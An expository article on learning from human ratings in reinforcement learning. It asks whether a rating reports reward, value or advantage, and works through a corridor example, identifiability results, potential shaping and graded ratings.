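# Learning from human ratings when it is unclear whether they measure reward, value or advantage

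## What a rating can report: reward, value or advantage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts step by step and learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model composing an answer. Normally a designer specifies the rewards in advance, but for many tasks, such as driving considerately, nobody knows how to. Instead, a person can watch the agent and rate its behaviour with numbers, from which a learning program works out what the agent should do.

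A rating is a number without a unit. Suppose a household robot interrupts the washing-up to fetch a dry towel, and the woman watching rates this 2 out of 5. She may mean that the trip itself was a small nuisance, which is a judgment about immediate reward. She may mean that the washing-up is now likely to turn out only moderately well, which is a judgment about long-run value. Or she may mean that wringing out the old towel would have been a better choice, which is a judgment about what researchers call advantage. The program receives a 2 in every case, so it has to assume which quantity she meant before it can use the rating. That assumption is its *interpretation* of the ratings.

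*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a version of the same ambiguity in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is eating them for her health, and perhaps dislikes them, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream. Alice makes a choice in this example, but a rating of 4 out of 5 for the vegetables would be ambiguous in the same way.

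### The quantities a rater might have in mind

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$. The *dynamics* $P(s'|s,a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$, which depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is the immediate worth of the step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets the reward depend on the next state as well. Averaging such a reward over next states reduces it to $R(s,a)$, and this loses nothing as long as the dynamics stay fixed.

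What the evaluator wants is a large total over time, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the discounted total is the *return*:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size, and a reward ten steps away for about a third. The *expected return* $J(\pi)$ of a policy is its return averaged over the randomness in the dynamics and in the policy.

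The *state value* is the expected return from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

In plain words, it is how good it is to be here, given how the agent will carry on. The *action value* fixes the next action too:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

This is how good it is to do $a$ now and carry on as usual afterwards. Subtracting the state value from the action value leaves the *advantage*:

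$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes advantage as the benefit of an action compared with the average action. This average weights each action by how often the agent's policy takes it. So if an agent always takes the same action in a state, that action's advantage is exactly zero, however good or bad the action is.

All three of these quantities depend on the policy $\pi$, and the reward does not. Saying that a rating reports "the value" of an action is therefore incomplete without saying what the agent does next. One natural choice is to assume that the agent will act as well as possible from then on, which is marked with a star. $V^*(s)$ is then the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ available in the state. As Skalse and Abate note, the advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is never positive, since it is zero for a best action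 and negative for any other. The other natural choice is to assume that the agent follows its current policy, mistakes included, and the two choices can give very different numbers.

Everyday language does not distinguish reward, value and advantage as these definitions do. The same textbook describes reward as a scalar "indicating the desirability of an action or state". This works as an informal description but would not work as an instruction to a rater, because a person asked how desirable an action is could honestly answer with $R$, $Q$ or $A$.

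### The corridor task

An invented example shows how reward, value and advantage differ. An agent starts in a corridor, where it can *walk*, which has a reward of −1 and takes it to a door, or *sit*, which has a reward of 0 and leaves it in the corridor. At the door it can *go*, which has a reward of 10 and ends the task, or *stay*, which has a reward of 0 and leaves it at the door. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the discount is 0.9.

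It is easiest to start at the end. Going through the door pays 10, and nothing follows. Staying pays nothing and at best postpones the 10 by a step:

- $Q^*(\text{door, go}) = 10$
- $Q^*(\text{door, stay}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$

So $V^*(\text{door}) = 10$. From the corridor, walking costs 1 and leads to a place worth 10 one step later:

- $Q^*(\text{corridor, walk}) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$
- $Q^*(\text{corridor, sit}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$

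The 8 in the last line is $V^*(\text{corridor})$, because an agent that sits for one step can still walk afterwards. Subtracting 8 from the corridor's action values and 10 from the door's gives the advantages.

A perfect rater would know the rewards, the dynamics and the discount, and would give each action an exact number. Her ratings would then depend only on whether she thinks she is reporting reward, value or advantage.

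| Where the agent is, and what it does | Rating if it reports reward $R$ | Rating if it reports optimal action value $Q^*$ | Rating if it reports optimal advantage $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: walk | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Corridor: sit | 0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| Door: go | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Door: stay | 0 | 9 | −1 |

If she rates states instead of actions, and reports optimal value, she writes 8 for the corridor and 10 for the door.

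*Walk* is the correct move, but it gets the lowest rating in the table when ratings measure reward. A zero means "nothing happened" in the reward column and "could not have done better" in the advantage column. *Stay* is a mistake but has a higher value than *walk* (9 versus 8) because the agent at the door is already close to the prize. Values are useful for comparing actions within a state, but across states they mostly reflect how good the state was to begin with. *Go* gets a 10 under both reward and value because the two are equal on the last step of any task, when there is no future reward to add.

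Subtracting $V^*(s)$ lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the value and advantage columns always rank a state's actions in the same order. The reward column can rank them differently, as it does in the corridor, where it puts *sit* above *walk*.

If the rater has the agent's current policy in mind instead of the optimal one, that policy matters just as much. Suppose an agent always sits in the corridor, though it would go through the door if it ever got there. Its state value in the corridor is 0. Walking would be worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, so the advantage of walking over sitting is 8. Once the agent always walks, the advantage of walking is 0, even though the act, its reward and its consequences are the same as before.

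A perfect rater also has correct beliefs, which is a stronger assumption under some interpretations than under others. Suppose the rater wrongly thinks that the way to the door is blocked, so that walking gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was. Her reward ratings in the corridor are still −1 for walking and 0 for sitting. But she now believes the corridor has value 0, so she gives the same two ratings if she is reporting value or advantage. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) makes the general point with a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where whether a move to the left looks like progress depends on whether the person judging believes that the grid wraps around at the edge.

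### Ratings of longer stretches

People often judge a clip of behaviour, not a single action. Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores that such a judgement might express. The *partial return* adds up the rewards inside the clip and ignores whatever comes after. The *cumulative advantage* adds up the optimal advantages of the actions in the clip. The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the value of the final state. They propose these as models of how people choose between two clips, but the same formulas are also candidates for what a person reports when rating one clip.

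If the task is deterministic, the scores include discounting and the rater's estimate is $V^*$, then the three scores for a one-step stretch are $R$, $A^*$ and $Q^*$. The scores therefore extend the three interpretations to longer stretches. Here are the scores for every two-step stretch that starts in the corridor.

| Stretch | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
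| Sit, sit | 0 | −1.52 | 6.48 |
| Sit, walk | −0.9 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Walk, stay | −1 | −0.9 | 7.1 |
| Walk, go | 8 | 0 | 8 |

(For *sit, walk*, the partial return is $0 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$, and the door reached at the end adds $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, which makes 7.2. Marklund and Van Roy write their formulas without a discount, and the table weights each later term by it.)

The bootstrapped return in each row is 8 more than the cumulative advantage, because 8 is the optimal value of the corridor, where all four stretches begin. Whenever the rater's estimates are right and the dynamics involve no chance, the two scores differ by the value of the starting state. Unlike these two scores, the partial return ranks the agent that never leaves its chair above the agent that has just reached the door, and it is high only for the stretch that includes the payoff.

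### Where the interpretations came from

The oldest approach is to treat the rating as reward. This needed no argument, because a reinforcement learner already takes a reward as input and a human score can serve as one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe two earlier systems that did this. Cobot, a software agent in the online text world LambdaMOO, used the approval and disapproval of other users as its reward signal. Thomaz and Breazeal's agent learned to work in a virtual kitchen by maximising the discounted sum of a trainer's feedback and the task's own reward.

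Knox and Stone themselves departed from this. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback, a function $H(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest prediction. They argue that a trainer who is paying attention judges an action "considering the long-term effects", so she has already looked ahead by the time she presses the button. They conclude that $H$ is "not an exact replacement" for a reward function. In the corridor example, this trainer is the rater who gives walking an 8. Knox and Stone offer the argument as an insight that motivates the design. Their experiments test whether agents trained this way learn quickly, but do not test what trainers mean by their feedback.

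Researchers use the terms for value functions somewhat loosely when they describe $H$. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe TAMER's feedback as examples of a reward function and, a few sentences later, as examples of $Q^*$. Both descriptions are defensible, because reward and value are the same for an agent that considers only the next rating. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the formula for $Q$ leaves only $R$. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the optimal action value, which has become the usual way to describe TAMER. But $Q^*$ and $A^*$ rank the actions in a state identically, so TAMER's rule for choosing actions gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

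The advantage interpretation comes from MacGlashan and colleagues, whose algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) adjusts the policy directly in proportion to the feedback. They argue from an experiment with online participants that people rate an action relative to what the agent has been doing. The rating is then an advantage under the agent's current policy, $A^\pi$, rather than the $A^*$ of the corridor table. They point out that such a rater will praise a mediocre action while the agent is still doing something worse, and punish the same action after the agent has learned something better. Knox and Stone had already suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but said that they had not studied it.

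In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) considers the central theoretical contribution of research on training agents by live feedback to be the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the Markov-decision-process sense. Yet the dominant methods for learning from human judgements derive a reward from them. Most of the systems that Kaufmann and colleagues survey assume that the person has a utility function, fit a model to her judgements, and then use the model as a reward. Those judgements are mostly comparisons, and Marklund and Van Roy credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with making the partial return the popular model of them. Both groups of researchers may be right about their own raters, since someone steering a robot in real time and someone grading finished clips are doing different jobs and need not report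 the same quantity.

### Identifiability, misspecification and policy loss

Three further terms describe what can go wrong between the rater's table and the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate define identifiability and misspecification for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Their definitions also cover ratings without changes. They use a function $f$ that maps a reward function to some kind of data, and one of their examples is the optimal action value. An interpretation is such a function, because it maps any reward function to the table that a perfect rater would write.

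A learner that sees only the table cannot distinguish between two reward functions that share it. Ratings make the reward function *identifiable up to* a set of changes $T$ when two reward functions share a table exactly if some change in $T$ turns one into the other. The definition assumes perfect and unlimited data, so more ratings of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity that remains. This ambiguity is harmless if the reward function is used only to find the best policy and every candidate consistent with the ratings has the same best policies as the true one.

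Suppose the true reward function is $R$, the rater writes the table $g(R)$, and the learner assumes that tables come from $f$. The learner's interpretation is *misspecified* if $f$ and $g$ differ. The learner infers some reward function $\hat{R}$ for which $f(\hat{R}) = g(R)$, meaning one that would have produced the observed numbers if the learner were right about the rater. The interpretation is still *robust* to the mistake, in Skalse and Abate's sense, if every such $\hat{R}$ is equivalent to $R$ in whatever respect matters, for instance in how it ranks policies.

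They add the condition that everything the rater might write must be possible under $f$. In the corridor, this condition fails if the rater reports rewards and the learner assumes they are optimal advantages. The rater writes 10 for *go*, but optimal advantages are never positive, so no reward function fits the rating. The learner's next step depends on the details of its algorithm.

*Policy loss* measures the damage in the evaluator's own currency. It is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy $\hat\pi$ that the agent ends up with, both reckoned with the true reward function:

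$$\text{policy loss} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$$

In the corridor, the best policy earns 8. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step earns about 6.53, a loss of 1.47 relative to the best policy. An agent that sits forever earns 0, a loss of 8. The worst possible agent takes the penalty for walking to the door and then stands there forever, so it earns −1, a loss of 9.

Some researchers use a simpler method and compare the learned reward function with the true one entry by entry. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close but reward very different behaviour, or be far apart but equivalent. In the corridor, doubling every reward changes the entry for *go* by 10 but doesn't change what the agent should do. Raising the reward for *sit* from 0 to 0.9 changes one entry by less than 1, but makes sitting for ever worth $0.9 / (1 - 0.9) = 9$, which is more than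 walking is worth.

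## Working out which reward functions the ratings can recover

Suppose a perfect rater rates every action in every state, and the learner knows which quantity she is reporting. Real ratings of the same kind will never be this good, so they can reveal no more than these do.

A learner that has optimal action values or optimal advantages can choose actions without the reward function by taking the highest-rated action in each state. But those numbers are specific to one environment. In the corridor task, walking has an optimal value of 8 because there is a door at the far end. If something blocks the corridor, so that walking leaves the agent where it was, that value is wrong. The reward of −1 for walking still holds, and an agent that knew this reward could work out that it should now sit.

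### Reward and action-value ratings

If the ratings measure reward, the table of ratings is the reward function. The learner doesn't have to infer anything further and only needs to plan with it.

If they report action values, the learner has to subtract the part of each rating that belongs to the future. Rearranging the definition of $Q^\pi$ gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')$$

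The inner sum is the value of the next state, which the learner can compute from the ratings given there. If the rater reports $Q^*$, the learner replaces that sum with the highest rating in the next state, so it doesn't need to know the policy separately. In the corridor:

- walk: $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$
- sit: $7.2 - 0.9 \times 8 = 0$
- go: $10 - 0 = 10$
- stay: $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$

These are the true rewards. No other reward function fits the ratings, because the formula leaves only one number for each action.

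The formula needs the right dynamics, discount and policy. For the agent that always sits in the corridor, sitting has a value of 0 and walking has a value of 8. A learner that mistakes these for optimal values computes the reward for sitting as $0 - 0.9 \times 8 = -7.2$, when the true reward is 0.

To recover the reward, the learner also needs the dynamics that the rater believes in. If she wrongly believes that the corridor is blocked, her action values there are −1 for walking and 0 for sitting. A learner that uses the true dynamics subtracts $0.9 \times 10$ from the −1 and infers a reward of −10 for walking. With that reward, the door isn't worth the trip, so the agent sits forever and loses the full 8. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a broad class of data sources that includes optimal action values, even a small mistake about the dynamics will make the learner infer the wrong best actions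 for some reward functions.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses in detail a further complication that arises when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the state and action. For example, walking down a corridor might reach the door only half the time. The reward for walking could be −1 whether or not it succeeds, or it could be 9 when it succeeds and −11 when it fails. Both average −1, and action values depend only on the average. A change that preserves the average reward of every action is called an *S′-redistribution*, because it redistributes reward over next states. It can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

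Their Theorem 3.1 states that $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$ each determine the reward function only up to redistribution over next states. A perfect rater's table of action values is a Q-function, so the theorem applies to those ratings too. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute and the recovery is unique, as in the corridor.

### State-value ratings

A person may find it easier to rate a situation, such as where the robot is standing, than an action. How the learner can use these ratings depends on what the reward is a function of.

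If the reward belongs to states alone, the learner can subtract the future just as before:

$$R(s) = V^\pi(s) - \gamma \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Skalse and colleagues note that the values of a known policy then uniquely identify the reward. For $V^*$, the average over the policy's actions becomes a maximum over all actions.

Their catalogue doesn't cover state values when the reward depends on the action, but the same subtraction shows what can be recovered. The left-hand side is now $\sum_a \pi(a|s) R(s,a)$, the policy's average reward in that state. The agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has a value of about 6.53 in the corridor and 9.09 at the door. From these two ratings the learner gets an average reward of −0.5 in the corridor and 5 at the door. Both are correct, but an average of −0.5 could mean a reward of −1 for walking and 0 for sitting, or the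 reverse.

Optimal state values give the learner a set of inequalities. No action can be worth more than the state it starts from, so

$$R(s,a) \le V^*(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

and at least one action in each state must reach the limit. The optimal values of 8 and 10 therefore imply that walking pays at most −1, sitting at most 0.8, going at most 10 and staying at most 1.

The true rewards satisfy this, with the rewards for walking and going at their limits. Suppose instead that the reward is −5 for walking and 0.8 for sitting, while the rewards at the door stay the same. Sitting forever then has a value of $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$, and walking has a value of only $-5 + 9 = 4$. A perfect rater would still rate the corridor 8 and the door 10. Opposite behaviours are optimal under the two reward functions, and an agent that settles on the wrong one sits forever.

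Sending the agent towards the highest-rated state it can reach, without working out a reward function, succeeds in the corridor only because the penalty for walking is small. If the penalty were 20, the optimal values would be 0 for the corridor and 10 for the door, and an agent heading for the door would incur a penalty of 20 to gain a discounted value of 9.

### Advantage ratings

Advantages fix the reward function up to *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

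$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves from the reward and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. Researchers often write the formula with the actual next state. *SUAF* (2026), a paper on estimating advantages, instead averages over next states, which keeps the reward a function of state and action.

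The claim has two halves. One is that shaping never changes an advantage. Follow any policy from a state $s_0$ and add up the extra terms along the way:

$$-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots$$

The potential added when the agent enters a state cancels the potential subtracted when it leaves. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, because the discount shrinks the last uncancelled term towards zero. Shaping therefore lowers both $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which leaves their difference, the advantage, unchanged. Every policy's value in a given state shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal and $A^*$ doesn't change either.

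The other half is that nothing except shaping leaves the advantages alone. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same advantages $A$ under a policy, and call the policy's state values $V_1$ and $V_2$. Combining the definitions of $Q$ and $A$ gives, for $i = 1, 2$,

$$R_i(s,a) = A(s,a) + V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

Now subtract one equation from the other and write $\Phi$ for $V_1 - V_2$. The advantages cancel, leaving

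$$R_2(s,a) - R_1(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The same steps work for optimal advantages, with $V_1^*$ and $V_2^*$ in place of $V_1$ and $V_2$. Skalse and colleagues give a slightly longer proof that also allows for redistribution over next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and characterises shaping terms as exactly the rewards whose advantage is zero under every policy.

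The equation for $R_i$ is also a recipe. Put any numbers in place of the state values (with 0 for the end of the task), and out comes a reward function that fits the ratings. The learner needs the dynamics and the discount for this, but it doesn't need to know which policy the rater had in mind. For the corridor, choose a potential of 5 for the door and 0 for the corridor:

| Action | True reward | Second reward | Optimal value under the second reward | Optimal advantage under both |
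|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | −1 | 3.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Sit | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| Go | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | −0.5 | 4 | −1 |

The second reward function moves half of the prize from the door to the earlier walk, which changes the reward for walking from negative to positive. A rater who reports advantages would give the same four numbers under either reward function.

The end of the task must have a potential of 0, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ. The agent never leaves the end, so any potential added on arrival would never be subtracted. If the end had a potential of −10 and the other states had 0, the reward for going would fall from 10 to 1. Walking would then be worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$, and the agent would do better to sit.

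If the potential is the state value, the shaped reward $R + \gamma \sum P V - V$ is the advantage. The table of advantages is therefore one of the reward functions that fit it, and a learner that adds up exact advantages is maximising a shaped version of the right reward. Skalse and Abate use this potential to pick one standard representative from each family of reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly imposes a normalisation to select a single reward function from those that fit a demonstrator's behaviour equally well. Such a normalisation is convenient for an algorithm, but it adds no evidence about what the person wants.

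Knowing a few of the rewards can let the learner work out the rest. Suppose it knows that sitting and staying have zero reward. Sitting keeps the agent in the corridor and has an advantage of −0.8, so the corridor's value satisfies $-0.8 = 0 + 0.9V - V$, which gives 8. The same calculation for staying gives the door a value of 10. With both state values known, the recipe returns rewards of −1 for walking and 10 for going. In general, one known reward in each state is enough, because it gives one linear equation per state and the discount guarantees that these equations have a single solution.

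Economists who study sequences of choices call this the anchor-action assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and proves that economists and machine-learning researchers had been studying the same model under different names. Both groups use choices rather than ratings as data, but they face the same ambiguity.

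### Which ambiguities matter

To decide when a remaining ambiguity is harmless, Skalse and colleagues treat data and uses in the same way. They represent a data source, such as an interpretation of ratings, as a function $f$. This function sorts all reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data. They call this sorting the *invariance partition* of $f$.

A use of the reward function is also a function, $g$, whose output might be the set of optimal policies. It sorts reward functions into groups too, and any reward function in the same group as the true one will do. The use *tolerates* the ambiguity of the data when

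$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Any two reward functions that produce the same data must also give the same result in use. If any two reward functions that produce the same data from source $f$ also produce the same data from source $g$, then $f$ is "no more ambiguous than" $g$.

One can check the condition by asking whether the output of $g$ could be computed from the data alone, treating the environment as known. Optimal advantages meet the condition when the goal is to find an optimal policy, since the best actions are the ones rated 0. Optimal state values do not meet it, because the true corridor and the one where sitting gives a reward of 0.8 have the same state values but different best policies.

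Taking the highest optimal action value in each state gives the optimal state values, so state values are always at least as ambiguous as action values. They can be much more ambiguous, as in the corridor example.

The framework also makes it possible to compare ratings with demonstrations. Theorem 3.2 concerns a demonstrator who behaves optimally and uses every optimal action when there are ties. Her behaviour determines the reward function only up to *optimality-preserving transformations*. A reward function $R_2$ is such a transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state with

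$$R_2(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Psi(s') \le \Psi(s)$$

where equality holds exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. (If the reward depends on the next state, $R_2(s,a)$ stands for its average.) Here $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of $R_2$, and it can be anything. The other actions can fall short of the limit by any amount. An optimal demonstrator reveals which advantages are zero, and her behaviour contains no information about the size of the rest.

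This matters if training stops before the agent reaches an optimal policy, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Suppose one agent sits half the time in the corridor and always goes at the door, while a second always walks in the corridor but stays half the time at the door. Their true expected returns are about 7.27 and 7.18. Changing the reward for sitting from 0 to −100 leaves walking and going optimal, so an optimal demonstrator would behave the same. But it lowers the first agent's return to about −84, so the second agent looks far better even though it is truly slightly worse. Advantage ratings rule this change out, because under the new reward a rater would have to give sitting about −101 instead of −0.8.

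The requirement about ties also matters. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that if an optimal demonstrator may leave out some optimal actions, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything she does. In a table of advantages, tied optimal actions appear as extra zeros.

Theorem 3.3 concerns a demonstrator who makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy takes each action with probability

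$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A^*(s,a'))}$$

where the *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets how strongly she favours better actions. Her behaviour determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution over next states, exactly as advantage ratings do. The reason is that someone who knows $\beta$ can convert the probabilities into advantages by comparing each action with the most frequent one:

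$$A^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'|s)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the corridor walks about 69% of the time and sits 31% of the time. The advantage of sitting is the logarithm of 0.31/0.69, or −0.8. At the door she goes 73% of the time and stays 27%, so the advantage of staying is −1. Her mistakes carry the information that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour lacks. An observer who didn't know $\beta$ could still tell that staying is 1.25 times as bad as sitting, but not how bad either is.

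A theorem about Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with a known temperature usually has a direct counterpart for ratings of optimal advantage. This is useful because far more researchers have studied demonstrations than ratings.

### When the environment stays the same, and when it changes

In the environment where the rater gave the ratings, advantages are enough to rank every policy, because shaping changes each policy's expected return by the same constant, the average potential of the starting state. In the example above, the corridor has a potential of 0, so the returns are the same under both reward functions. Walking and going earns $3.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 8$ under the second reward function and also earns 8 under the true one. Walking to the door and standing there forever earns −1 under both.

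Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number. Reward functions with the same advantages differ only by these changes. The same is true of reward functions with the same optimal advantages, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals.

If the corridor is blocked, each step of walking earns a true reward of −1 and achieves nothing, so the agent does best by sitting still and earning 0. But the second reward function gives 3.5 for every step walked, or 35 in total if the agent never stops. An agent using it therefore walks into the obstruction forever, for a true return of −10.

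The 3.5 included a bonus of 4.5 for reaching the door, which the agent no longer reaches. If the learner had stored the shaping term as a function of the actual next state, the bonus would have disappeared when the way through was closed, leaving the correct −1. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. But the learner cannot tell from the ratings that it should store the reward this way, because every walk in the old corridor reached the door and the rater never judged one that failed.

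Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that, when the reward may depend on the next state, the old data don't constrain the average reward of an action whose dynamics have changed. Whatever averages we choose for the affected actions under the new dynamics, some reward function has exactly those averages and fits the old data perfectly. For each affected action, the old data give one equation for the rewards of the possible next states, and the chosen average gives another. Both equations can be solved at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. In the corridor, a reward of 1,000 for walking and failing to reach the door fits every rating, because walking never failed in the old data.

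The theorem applies to anything computable from a Q-function, including action values, state values and advantages. It also applies to reward ratings if the rater scores the action without regard to its outcome. Skalse and Abate add that changing the dynamics in a single state, however slightly, is enough to allow the worst case, in which two reward functions that fit the same data differ as much as possible in the new environment. That is a distance of 1 on their scale for comparing reward functions, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way.

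These results prove only that a bad reward function fits the data, and a learner that prefers simple explanations might never choose it. The strong version also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the learner has good reason to think the reward doesn't vary this way, then reward ratings and action-value ratings recover $R(s,a)$ uniquely, and that reward function remains correct under new dynamics. Advantage ratings don't guarantee this even under the same assumption, as the blocked corridor shows.

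Changing the discount can also lead to the wrong policy. Shaping with a potential of −100 at both the corridor and the door changes the rewards to 9 for walking, 10 for sitting, 110 for going and 10 for staying, but leaves the advantages unchanged. At a discount of 0.9, collecting 10 forever is worth 100, so the agent still prefers to go through the door for 110. At 0.95, collecting 10 forever is worth 200, so the agent sits in the corridor forever, even though the true best policy is still to walk to the door and go through it. Skalse and Abate prove that no data source that is unaffected by shaping can guarantee the right policy under a different discount, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

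Ratings from a second environment can rule out some reward functions. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which credits this idea to Rolland and colleagues, the learner creates different environments for the agent whose rewards it wants to infer. In the blocked corridor, a rater who reports optimal advantage gives sitting a 0 and walking a −1. The reward function in which walking is a pleasure would require 0 for walking and −3.5 for sitting, so the learner can discard it. Any shaping that gives the corridor and the door the same potential, such as the −100 above, still fits the ratings. The learner could rule that out too if it knew that sitting has no reward.

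Some kinds of extra data do not help. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total rewards of complete episodes cannot reveal shaping that gives every starting state a potential of 0. Even if the rater gave the exact total for every episode that begins in the corridor, we therefore could not rule out the pleasant walk, because both reward functions give the same totals.

The table shows which reward functions can be recovered from exact ratings under each interpretation. Rewards depend on the state and action, except where the table mentions a reward on states alone. If the reward also depends on the next state, exact ratings don't determine how it varies with the next state under any of the interpretations.

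| Interpretation | What the learner must know | What it recovers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $R$ | Nothing more | $R(s,a)$ | Nothing |
| Action value $Q^\pi$ | Dynamics, discount and policy | $R(s,a)$ | Nothing |
| Optimal action value $Q^*$ | Dynamics and discount | $R(s,a)$ | Nothing |
| State value $V^\pi$ | Dynamics, discount and policy | The reward, if it belongs to states alone; otherwise the policy's average reward in each state | How the average divides among actions |
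| Optimal state value $V^*$ | Dynamics and discount | The reward, if it belongs to states alone; otherwise an upper limit for each action | Which actions reach their limits, and how far the others fall short |
| Advantage $A^\pi$ or $A^*$ | Dynamics and discount (neither is needed to read the best actions off $A^*$) | $R(s,a)$ up to potential shaping | One potential for every state except the end of the task |

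## Allowing for grades, noise and comparisons

Few raters write exact numbers. They give stars, thumbs or labels such as "good" and "bad", and a learner can't infer from the labels alone how far apart they are. A simple model treats the rater as having an exact score in mind, which may be a reward, a value or an advantage, and converting it into a grade on her own scale. The learner's only information about that scale is that a higher score never gets a lower grade.

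### What an unknown scale destroys

A *greedy learner* picks the highest-rated action in each state. It needs only the order of the actions within a state, so as long as different scores get different grades, it picks the same action as it would with the exact scores. This holds even if the rater uses a different scale in every state.

A *planning learner* treats ratings as rewards and maximises their discounted sum, which depends on how the grades are spaced. Suppose the corridor rater reports reward with thumbs, which the learner records as −1 for down, 0 for no reaction and 1 for up. Of the four rewards, this changes only the one for going, from 10 to 1. Their order is the same as before, and zero is still zero. But walking to the door and going through it now earns $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$, so the agent sits forever and loses the full 8. Walking is worthwhile only if the rating for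 going is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the size of the penalty for walking, and the order of the four grades doesn't settle whether it is. (A scale from 1 to 5 also adds a positive constant to every step, which can reward an agent for never finishing.)

An unknown scale does less harm when the ratings are action values. Any table of numbers is the optimal action-value function for the reward function that the subtraction formula returns. If the rater replaces 7.2, 8, 9 and 10 with grades of 1 to 4, the learner computes a reward of −0.8 for sitting and −1.6 for walking. Both rewards are wrong, but walking is still the best action in the corridor because its grade is higher. This is no longer guaranteed if the dynamics change.

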